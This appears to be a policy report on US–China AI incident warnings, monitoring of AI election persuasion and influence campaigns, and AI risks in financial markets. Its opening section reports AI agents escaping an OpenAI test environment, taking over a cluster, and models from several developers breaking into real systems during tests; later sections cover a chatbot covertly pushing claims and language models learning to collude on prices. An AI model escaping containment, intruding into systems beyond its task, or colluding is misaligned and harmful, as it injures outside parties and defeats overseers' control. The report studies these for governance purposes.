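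The developer will usually know about an incident before its government does, but Lim and Kok point out that the plan has no role for private companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that Congress pass a law on incident reporting by AI developers. Without a domestic duty to report, American officials could have a working terminal but no information about an incident to send.

A warning could be short. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side gives limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. A useful alert could list the network addresses that a runaway model is using, without describing how the model works, so that the other country could block them.

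The receiving government then has to decide whether to believe the warning. A state that had hacked its rival on purpose could use the channel to call the operation an accident. Details the receiver can check against its own network records, such as times and addresses, would make this lie harder but would not reveal the sender's intentions. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have neither shared criteria for giving notice nor a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore still misread a technical failure as an attack.

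### If a test reached a Chinese network

AI developers have already had incidents that might call for a warning. About 700 agents took part in the July escape from OpenAI's test environment. They attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, according to IFP.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered companies'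 systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

OpenAI said that in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. China might have suspected one if the same model had entered a similar service there.

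Nothing the two governments have published would clearly require a warning. A rule based on borders would cover the case. Under a rule based on national security, Washington could argue that an intrusion into a statistics service falls below the threshold if no patient records were exposed, while Beijing could treat any intrusion into a government system as a security matter. A rule based on loss of control would lead to a dispute over the cause, because the developer might blame a badly configured test and the victim might blame the model.

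The victim's government might also find out first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators between one and four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. An intrusion that hurt nobody might not count as a critical safety incident. Beijing could therefore trace the intruder to an American data centre and start planning a response before anyone in Washington knew about the test.

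Even a government that knew in time would have reasons to stay silent:

- The warning would show a rival what an unreleased model can do.
- If it described the software flaw that the model had used, Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw elsewhere before companies repaired it.
- An admission could expose the developer to lawsuits and embarrass a government that regularly accuses China of hacking.
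- Once Washington had a habit of reporting accidents, Beijing would have more reason to treat an unreported intrusion as deliberate, which would make American spying riskier.

Staying silent is also risky, because China might discover both the intrusion and the attempt to hide it. Suppose that admitting the intrusion does 1 unit of political damage to Washington and that getting caught in silence does 4. Washington then does better to give notice if it thinks the chance that China will trace the intrusion without help is greater than one in four. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example suggests that the incidents governments will report are those the other side would probably discover anyway.

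Such reports would still be useful, because an early explanation could prevent retaliation. But a government would have little reason to report an escape that its own laboratory had contained, even if that escape revealed more about the danger of new models.

### Cold War hotlines and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals, using teleprinters instead of telephones. Neither side had to use it. Lyndon Johnson used the link during the Middle East war of June 1967 to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, and were not joining the war. The AI channel is likewise supposed to let governments explain events that look hostile.

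The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. They also had to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that posed such a risk. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. The hotline carried urgent messages. A serious AI incident is far harder to define than a nuclear detonation, though, and private companies own most frontier models, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons.

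In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices in standard formats about missile launches, inspections and weapons movements. They had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. This routine exchange showed each side that the channel worked and that someone was reading its messages.

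In 2013 the United States and Russia also agreed to use the centres to warn each other about cyber incidents, a problem closer to AI. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through this channel to protest against Russian hacking. Russia denied responsibility, and the channel gave neither side a way to settle the dispute.

The United States has had less success calling China in a crisis. The two governments set up a line between their leaders in 1998. Lim and Kok recall that when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the next year, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. The countries agreed on a telephone line between their defence ministries in 2008, but in February 2023 China's defence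 minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chinese officials are often unwilling to talk in a crisis until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. Beijing also cuts off contact in protest, as it did with several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese analysts say crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

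China has given warnings when it saw an advantage in it. In September 2024 it notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Officials in Beijing don't have to improvise an answer to a written notice, so an AI channel may work better if it carries standard forms instead of telephone calls. Regular test messages would also show whether anyone was on duty.

The AI talks are also vulnerable because they grew out of trade negotiations. The officials leading them can settle tariffs and AI safety together, but a trade dispute could interrupt both sets of talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

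### A habit of talking or a substitute for limits

Supporters of the channel think its modesty is an advantage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel requires only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Chan thinks Beijing's official approval is valuable in itself because it allows Chinese experts and agencies to take part.

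The channel could also let both leaders announce progress on AI safety without restraining anyone. In September Trump welcomed the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects the channel to build some confidence but have little effect on the competition, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

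Cold War history offers little evidence that agreements to communicate replace limits on weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. The 1971 agreement on accidents came out of the same talks that produced the SALT I limits in 1972. But in both cases the governments were already negotiating limits. The US–China hotlines have existed since 1998 without leading to any, so communication alone is not enough to produce them.

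A negotiation on AI limits would need better evidence than governments have now. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the Brookings event covered by China Daily that arms control is the wrong framework at this stage, partly because the necessary data do not exist. He would start with standards and guidelines. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

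Incident reports could supply some of the missing data. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without a reporting mechanism, governments cannot collect cases or learn how the risks develop. But the record would be incomplete if each government reported only what its rival was likely to discover. The two sides would have to exchange test results as well as warnings to learn about failures that occurred only in the laboratory.

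## Monitoring AI systems that can influence elections

AI can affect an election by persuading voters in conversation, by helping propagandists run fake accounts and organisations, or by producing false images and recordings. Monitoring each of these requires different evidence, most of which private companies hold. The United States and China have no agreement on monitoring any of them. The incident channel they agreed in September would help little, because a government that deliberately interferes in an election will not report itself.

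### What a monitor would need

| What to monitor | Data needed | Who holds it | What a finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that persuade | The model, its hidden instructions, samples of its conversations | AI developers | A corrected model, a warning to users, a fine |
| Accounts and networks | Logins, payments, posting patterns, prompts typed into chatbots | Social media platforms, AI developers, intelligence agencies | Closed accounts, public exposure, sanctions |
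| Origin of images and recordings | The original file and any marks added by a camera or AI generator | Publishers, platforms, makers of cameras and generators | A label, a correction, removal |

Evidence about whether content is genuine does not establish whether the accounts spreading it are genuine or how many people it persuades. Thousands of fake accounts may spread a genuine photograph, and a chatbot that openly campaigns for a party may persuade more people than a forged video.

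Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe how Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025. Users who had asked about baseball could easily notice these claims, but a subtler bias would be harder to catch. Researchers can put the same political questions to a chatbot from many accounts and compare the answers, but only the developer can see the hidden instructions and what the chatbot told each user. A government that demanded those conversations would also learn what its citizens ask about politics, and no government is likely to let a rival read its citizens' conversations.

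### How much chatbots persuade

*Nature* and *Science* each published a large study of AI persuasion in December 2025. The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. It assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted more, by about 10 points.

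*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

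A model's size mattered less than its training. Ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. A second model, trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, chose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run such a model on a laptop, so monitoring only the developers of frontier models would miss it.

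Chatbots were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that inaccuracies were more common when a chatbot supported right-wing positions. Accuracy may therefore be better to monitor than persuasion, since an examiner can check a claim about unemployment without judging which party should win. The examiner would still have to decide which claims to check, and both parties would scrutinize that choice.

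Newer models have since beaten campaign advertisements in a direct comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling OpenAI's models to use more information made them less persuasive, contrary to what Hackenburg and colleagues had found, so a test of one model does not reliably predict how another will perform. The comparison with the video slightly favors the chatbots, because participants typically exchanged seven turns with them but watched the video for a minute at most.

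### From an experiment to an election

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with an AI system. In the *Nature* study they also knew that it would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) warns that the effects may differ in real campaigns. A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale will probably still vote the same way.

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also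 had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a mock ballot proposal (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot had few chances to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw the subject mentioned. If the whole covert effect came from the other 60 percent, it would be 0.057 standard deviations per person, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

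The experiment probably understates the danger in one respect. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but many may ask about candidates in the weeks before a vote, starting the political conversation themselves. But most people have firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about basic income, so they may be harder to sway. A monitor with limited staff would learn more by testing how popular chatbots answer questions about voting than by searching millions of everyday conversations for hidden political content.

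A rough calculation suggests that even a strong effect would change few election results. Suppose a campaign persuades 2 percent of voters to have one open conversation with a chatbot, each conversation works as well as those in the field experiment, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until voting day. The campaign would gain 0.02 × 21 × 0.4, or about 0.17 percentage points of the vote. If those votes came from its opponent, the margin would change by 0.34 points. That would have changed the result of the 2000 American presidential election, when 537 votes separated the candidates in Florida, but few others. The opponent could also use chatbots to offset the gain.

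### The Russian and Iranian campaigns on ChatGPT

Covert campaigns can avoid having to start a conversation by placing their material where people already look for news. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed accounts behind two such campaigns. Russians had run a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Iranians had invented seven journalists and used their names to offer small publications articles about the war between the United States and Iran.

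OpenAI could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that they also discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which persuaded OpenAI that they controlled the center. The center's employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for and wrote most of its research themselves, so a social media platform would have seen real people posting original work. OpenAI had the decisive evidence only because the operators used ChatGPT for their paperwork, and a more careful group would have used a model on its own computers.

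OpenAI could not tell who had ordered either campaign. Both groups hid their locations with virtual private networks. Evidence from the Russian campaign pointed to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly continues the influence work of the Wagner mercenary group, but OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian group appeared to be a business working for a client OpenAI could not identify. The Russian group's reports were not fully reliable, because it took credit for events it had not caused. A company may also see only part of an operation, because propagandists may use different AI models at different stages of their work (OpenAI, February 2026, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*).

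The material spread further than in most campaigns OpenAI has exposed:

- In Ecuador, the Russians circulated a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.
- In Bolivia, they faked a recording of a water company employee who said the government was about to cut off La Paz, and the government had to deny it.
- In Peru, they posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.
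- The Iranians placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. Their social media comments attracted few replies.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale of impact. Most earlier campaigns had scored 1 or 2, including two linked to China that used fake American accounts to join a dispute over data centres, CyberScoop reported in June. The scale measures how far a story spreads. A government's denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, but not how many voters believed it. Nothing published about either campaign shows that it changed a vote.

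Closing the accounts may not stop the people involved for long, since they can open new ones or switch to another model. Investigators also tend to find these operations late. The first Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the company announced the closures. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the deleted accounts' records, so they must trust the company's judgement about activity on its own service.

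Public exposure can still help people whose names a front organisation uses without their knowledge. In August, OpenAI identified another Russian operation, centred on the International Burke Institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

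### Labels on images and recordings

Platforms can label a picture or recording as AI-generated even if nobody knows who posted it. The company that makes the generator adds a hidden pattern, called a watermark, to the file or attaches a signed record of the file's origin. The platform's software checks for either one and shows a label if it finds it. Some cameras attach similar signed records to genuine photographs.

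Labeling depends on cooperation at every step. A screenshot removes an attached record, a propagandist can alter a downloadable generator so that it leaves no watermark, and a platform may not check for either. An unlabeled recording may therefore still be fake. The people who faked the Bolivian recording, for example, had no reason to label it. Labels work best on material from people who follow the rules, and identifying that material leaves investigators with fewer files to examine.

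The European Union's AI Act has required labels on authentic-looking AI content since 2 August 2026. The duties bind both the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, according to Constantin's *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (2026). Providers of generators already on sale by then had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking output, according to the British law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could weaken enforcement.

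China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. A technical standard for marks might therefore be one of the easier things for countries to agree on, because it covers how a file was made, not whether its message is acceptable. But hidden marks can include the name of the service and a reference number, which could help a government find the author of a satirical video. American law is also less settled than China's. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes and ruled that it probably violated the right to free speech.

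### Election systems in the EU AI Act

The AI Act also classes systems as high-risk if their purpose is to sway the result of an election or referendum, or to change how people vote. Developers may sell such systems only after assessing their risks. These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, so they will not be in force for France's next presidential election.

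The Commission's draft guidelines set two conditions. The developer must intend the system to influence voters, and voters must be directly exposed to its output. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A party's chatbot that argues for its candidate | A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review |
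| Software that targets political advertisements | Software that schedules rallies or organises volunteers |
| An application that tells voters which party matches their views | An official chatbot that gives polling times and places |

Ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by a network of European democracy organisations, finds that the draft could cover a general chatbot if nothing stops the chatbot from giving voting advice, but says the draft needs a clearer rule on this. A company that secretly instructed its assistant to favour a candidate would meet the test of intent, but a regulator would first have to discover the instruction.

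The Act would not have covered most of what the Russian operators did. They worked outside the EU, targeted voters in Latin America, and used a general assistant largely for office work. Even in Europe, a law on the sale of AI systems is hard to enforce against a foreign agency that hides its identity. It can restrain political parties, advertisers and developers because they have offices and bank accounts there.

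### Why rival powers would struggle to agree

The governments that would have to sign an agreement are among those suspected of trying to influence foreign elections and public opinion. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections between 1946 and 2000. In 2024 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines.

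The major powers disagree about what counts as election interference. American officials usually mean covert or deceptive action. China, Russia and their partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation signed an agreement in 2009 that treats information harmful to a country's political system as a security threat, whether or not it is true. Under that definition, an accurate American broadcast about corruption in Beijing could count as interference. Taiwan is another difficulty, because China considers Taiwanese elections an internal matter and would probably reject any foreign complaint about them.

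A promise limited to elections would also be lopsided. China holds no contested national elections, so it would gain little from an American promise not to interfere in elections. In return for its own promise, it might ask the United States to stop supporting dissidents or foreign-language broadcasts, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

An older pledge failed because a government could disown the organisation involved. In 1933 the Soviet Union promised, in exchange for American recognition, not to spread propaganda in the United States or shelter groups that sought to overthrow the American government. Two years later American communists attended a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. The United States protested, and the Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for the organisation. A government accused of running the Social Research Center could give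 the same answer.

Even a well-meant monitor can end up controlling political speech. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had come first. Romanian journalists later reported that a rival party had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up promoting him. The agencies' first account was therefore incomplete, but the court had already cancelled millions of votes. In the United States, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed his department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025 and accused it of censoring Americans. A joint monitor with China, whose government routinely censors political speech, would face stronger objections.

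### Voting systems and company reports

A pledge not to tamper with voting systems would avoid most of these arguments. It could cover voter registers, counting machines and the computers that report results without requiring anyone to judge political speech, though it would not have applied to either campaign in OpenAI's report. The United States has classed voting systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so the UN rule of 2015 arguably protects them already. Proving who broke into a system would be as hard as after any other cyberattack, but election officials can compare a machine's count with paper ballots and correct the result before they know who changed it. That reduces what a government could gain by tampering, and so what it would give up by promising not to.

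Limited assurances may sometimes work. CNN reported that Xi Jinping told Joe Biden in November 2023 that China would not interfere in the 2024 U.S. presidential election. American intelligence agencies later judged that China was not trying to influence that race, although it was targeting some candidates for Congress. Beijing may have kept its word, or it may have seen no advantage in either presidential candidate.

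Companies could help uncover covert campaigns by sharing reports, without a treaty. In February 2024, 20 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese-owned TikTok, signed a voluntary accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Under a stronger arrangement, if OpenAI found someone inventing journalists, it would send the fake journalists' names, website addresses and digital fingerprints of their images to other developers and platforms. Each company would search its own records, act on what it found and publish the result, without having to hand over users' private conversations.

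Such reports would be more credible if independent researchers could examine a sample of the evidence and if people could appeal a ban. A dissident who uses a false name and a private network to avoid the police can look much like a propagandist. The companies would also need to report on their own governments, which would be a considerable risk for an American company that depends on U.S. government contracts or a Chinese company that needs the Chinese government's permission to operate.

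## Monitoring AI systems that can move financial markets

Financial supervisors can demand records from banks and trading firms and trace most orders to the firms that placed them. Exchanges can stop trading within seconds. But supervisors know much less about which orders come from AI, or how many firms rely on the same model. The United States and China have no agreement on AI in finance, but both belong to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which was founded in 2009 to watch for financial dangers that cross borders. The FSB has been trying to learn more about how financial firms use AI.

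### How AI could disturb a market

Banks and funds that train their software on similar data, or buy it from the same developer, may all sell at once. Their sales push prices down, which triggers the software's loss limits and causes more selling. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that wide adoption of AI could increase this kind of herding.

Even a weak correlation between firms' trades can move a market if there are many firms. Suppose 100 firms each buy or sell a random amount of a share. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the trades cancel out, and the firms' net trade is typically 10 times one firm's usual amount. If the correlation between any two firms is only 0.1, the net trade is typically about 33 times one firm's usual amount, the square root of 100 × (1 + 99 × 0.1). A supervisor who examined each firm separately would miss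 this risk.

Trading programs may also learn not to compete hard with one another, because they all earn more that way. Each then places smaller orders, prices reflect less of what traders know, and other investors pay more to buy and sell. The market also has fewer active traders to absorb a shock.

Dependence on a few suppliers can disrupt firms even when their strategies differ. If a popular model or cloud service fails, many firms lose it at once and may stop offering to trade until it returns. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. EconoTimes reports in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) that a paper for the European Central Bank, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), finds that shared technology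 can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks.

Some evidence suggests that investors already depend on AI tools such as ChatGPT. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found changes in trading volume, price swings and trading costs during ChatGPT outages. But the FSB found little evidence so far that AI makes firms' trades move together enough to affect markets.

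### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. This "flash crash" involved older automated trading programs, which followed rules that people had written. The two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

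Prices were already falling that day because of fears about European government debt. A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

| New York time | Event |
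|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had built up about 3,300 contracts, start selling too; the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds; offers to buy have shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level |
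| 3:00 | Most shares have returned to prices that reflect their value |

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. In those 14 seconds they mostly passed contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep them. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. Each minute it aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, so if volume rose from 10,000 contracts to 40,000, its target would rise from 900 to 3,600. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

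The fall then spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically, and some firms withdrew from the market. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The five-second pause worked because it interrupted the feedback loop between volume and selling and gave buyers time to return. But regulators needed almost five months to reconstruct the events, and their explanation did not settle the matter. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out that the fund's order made up less than 9 percent of the volume during its execution. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official account had not mentioned, with placing large orders that day that he meant to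 cancel, to push the price down. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016.

An investigation of a crash involving modern AI could be even harder. Anyone who read the fund's program could find the 9 percent rule, but a neural network has no such line of code. Investigators would have to run the model repeatedly under similar conditions to find out what made it sell. They could do this only if the firm had kept the exact version of the model it was using and the data the model received.

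### Programs that learn not to compete

Economists have studied learned collusion mostly in simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two companies, each using its own program to set prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run profit from each action and updates the estimate after every round. They chose among 15 prices and had a memory of only the previous round. They could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

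The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 percent, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 percent, the profit if the companies acted as a monopoly. The programs generally reached between 70 and 90 percent. In the main example, two companies reached 85 percent, three 64 percent and four 56 percent, so extra competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, as human cartels do to deter members from undercutting each other.

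*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a financial market in which programs traded using Q-learning. The programs knew what an asset was worth and chose how much of it to buy or sell, while other investors traded at random. A large order moves the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone who has the same information. The programs learned to place smaller orders than competing traders would, and earned more as a result. Prices became less accurate and the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

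The simulated trading programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could tell from the price that another had traded too aggressively, and punish it by trading aggressively itself. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer detect this from the price, but they still held back. They had given up on large orders after a few unlucky losses, before they could learn that such orders were usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call the second cause "artificial stupidity".

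A supervisor might detect the punishments in trading records, because a burst of aggressive orders would follow each deviation, but the shared learning error would leave no such pattern. Both could be hard to prosecute because American law against price-fixing generally requires proof of an agreement, and these programs never made one. Supervisors could instead test trading programs in a simulated market before firms use them, although the result would depend on which other programs the simulation included.

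Collusion is harder to learn in real markets than in these simulations. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable market, whereas real traders face changing conditions and new competitors. The best evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This fits the simulations, but a stock market has far more competitors than a town with two petrol stations.

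### Experiments with language-model traders

Language models may not need the long period of trial and error, because they have already learned a good deal about business strategy in training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. Within 300 rounds, the models were charging well above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Models instructed to put long-run profit first charged more than models whose instructions also mentioned that lower prices bring more sales. A supervisor would therefore need to see the instructions as well as know which model is in use.

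Experiments on herding have been more reassuring. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a trading game in which human players usually drive an asset's price far above its known value before it crashes. Language models mostly kept the price close to that value. The Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a private clue about an asset and showed them what earlier traders had done. The models relied on their own clue more than human traders had, though they followed the crowd when told to maximise profit.

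But Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. This similarity is harmless while the models are right about an asset's value, but it would matter most if they were all wrong at the same time. None of these experiments used the models of late 2026, which may trade differently.

### What supervisors can see and stop

Supervisors already have four tools that they could adapt to AI.

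| Tool | What it provides now | What it lacks for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trade records | The firm behind an order and, in some markets, the program | The model and instructions behind the program |
| Trading halts | Time for people to check prices and return to the market | An effect on the cause of the selling |
| Stress tests | Firms' estimates of their losses and likely responses | Tests of how firms' AI models would interact |
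| Supplier reporting | Lists of firms' technology contracts | A full view of the suppliers' own suppliers |

Since 2018, firms in the European Union have had to report which person or algorithm decided on each trade. In the United States, the SEC ordered a single record of all stock and options orders in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. China requires firms to register automated trading before they start. Its exchanges can also act quickly. On 19 February 2024, the fund manager Lingjun sold about 2.6 billion yuan ($360 million) of shares within the first minute of trading, and the next day the exchanges barred it from trading for three days. Finding a hundred small sellers that use the same model is much harder than tracing one large seller.

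A trading halt is the most dependable of the four because it doesn't require anyone to know whether AI is involved. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, and did so four times in March 2020. But a badly designed halt can make a crash worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading if the market fell by 5 percent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before the market shut, and on 7 January it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. AI traders that had learned to anticipate a halt could cause the same rush in much less time.

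Stress tests could show how firms would react to each other. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers and funds how they would respond to an invented market shock. It then described the combined effect of their answers and asked them to respond again. Supervisors could repeat the exercise with the firms' AI systems, feeding each the same prices and news and adding up the orders. The test's value would depend on the scenario, but it would reveal any correlation between the systems' orders, which no firm could see by itself.

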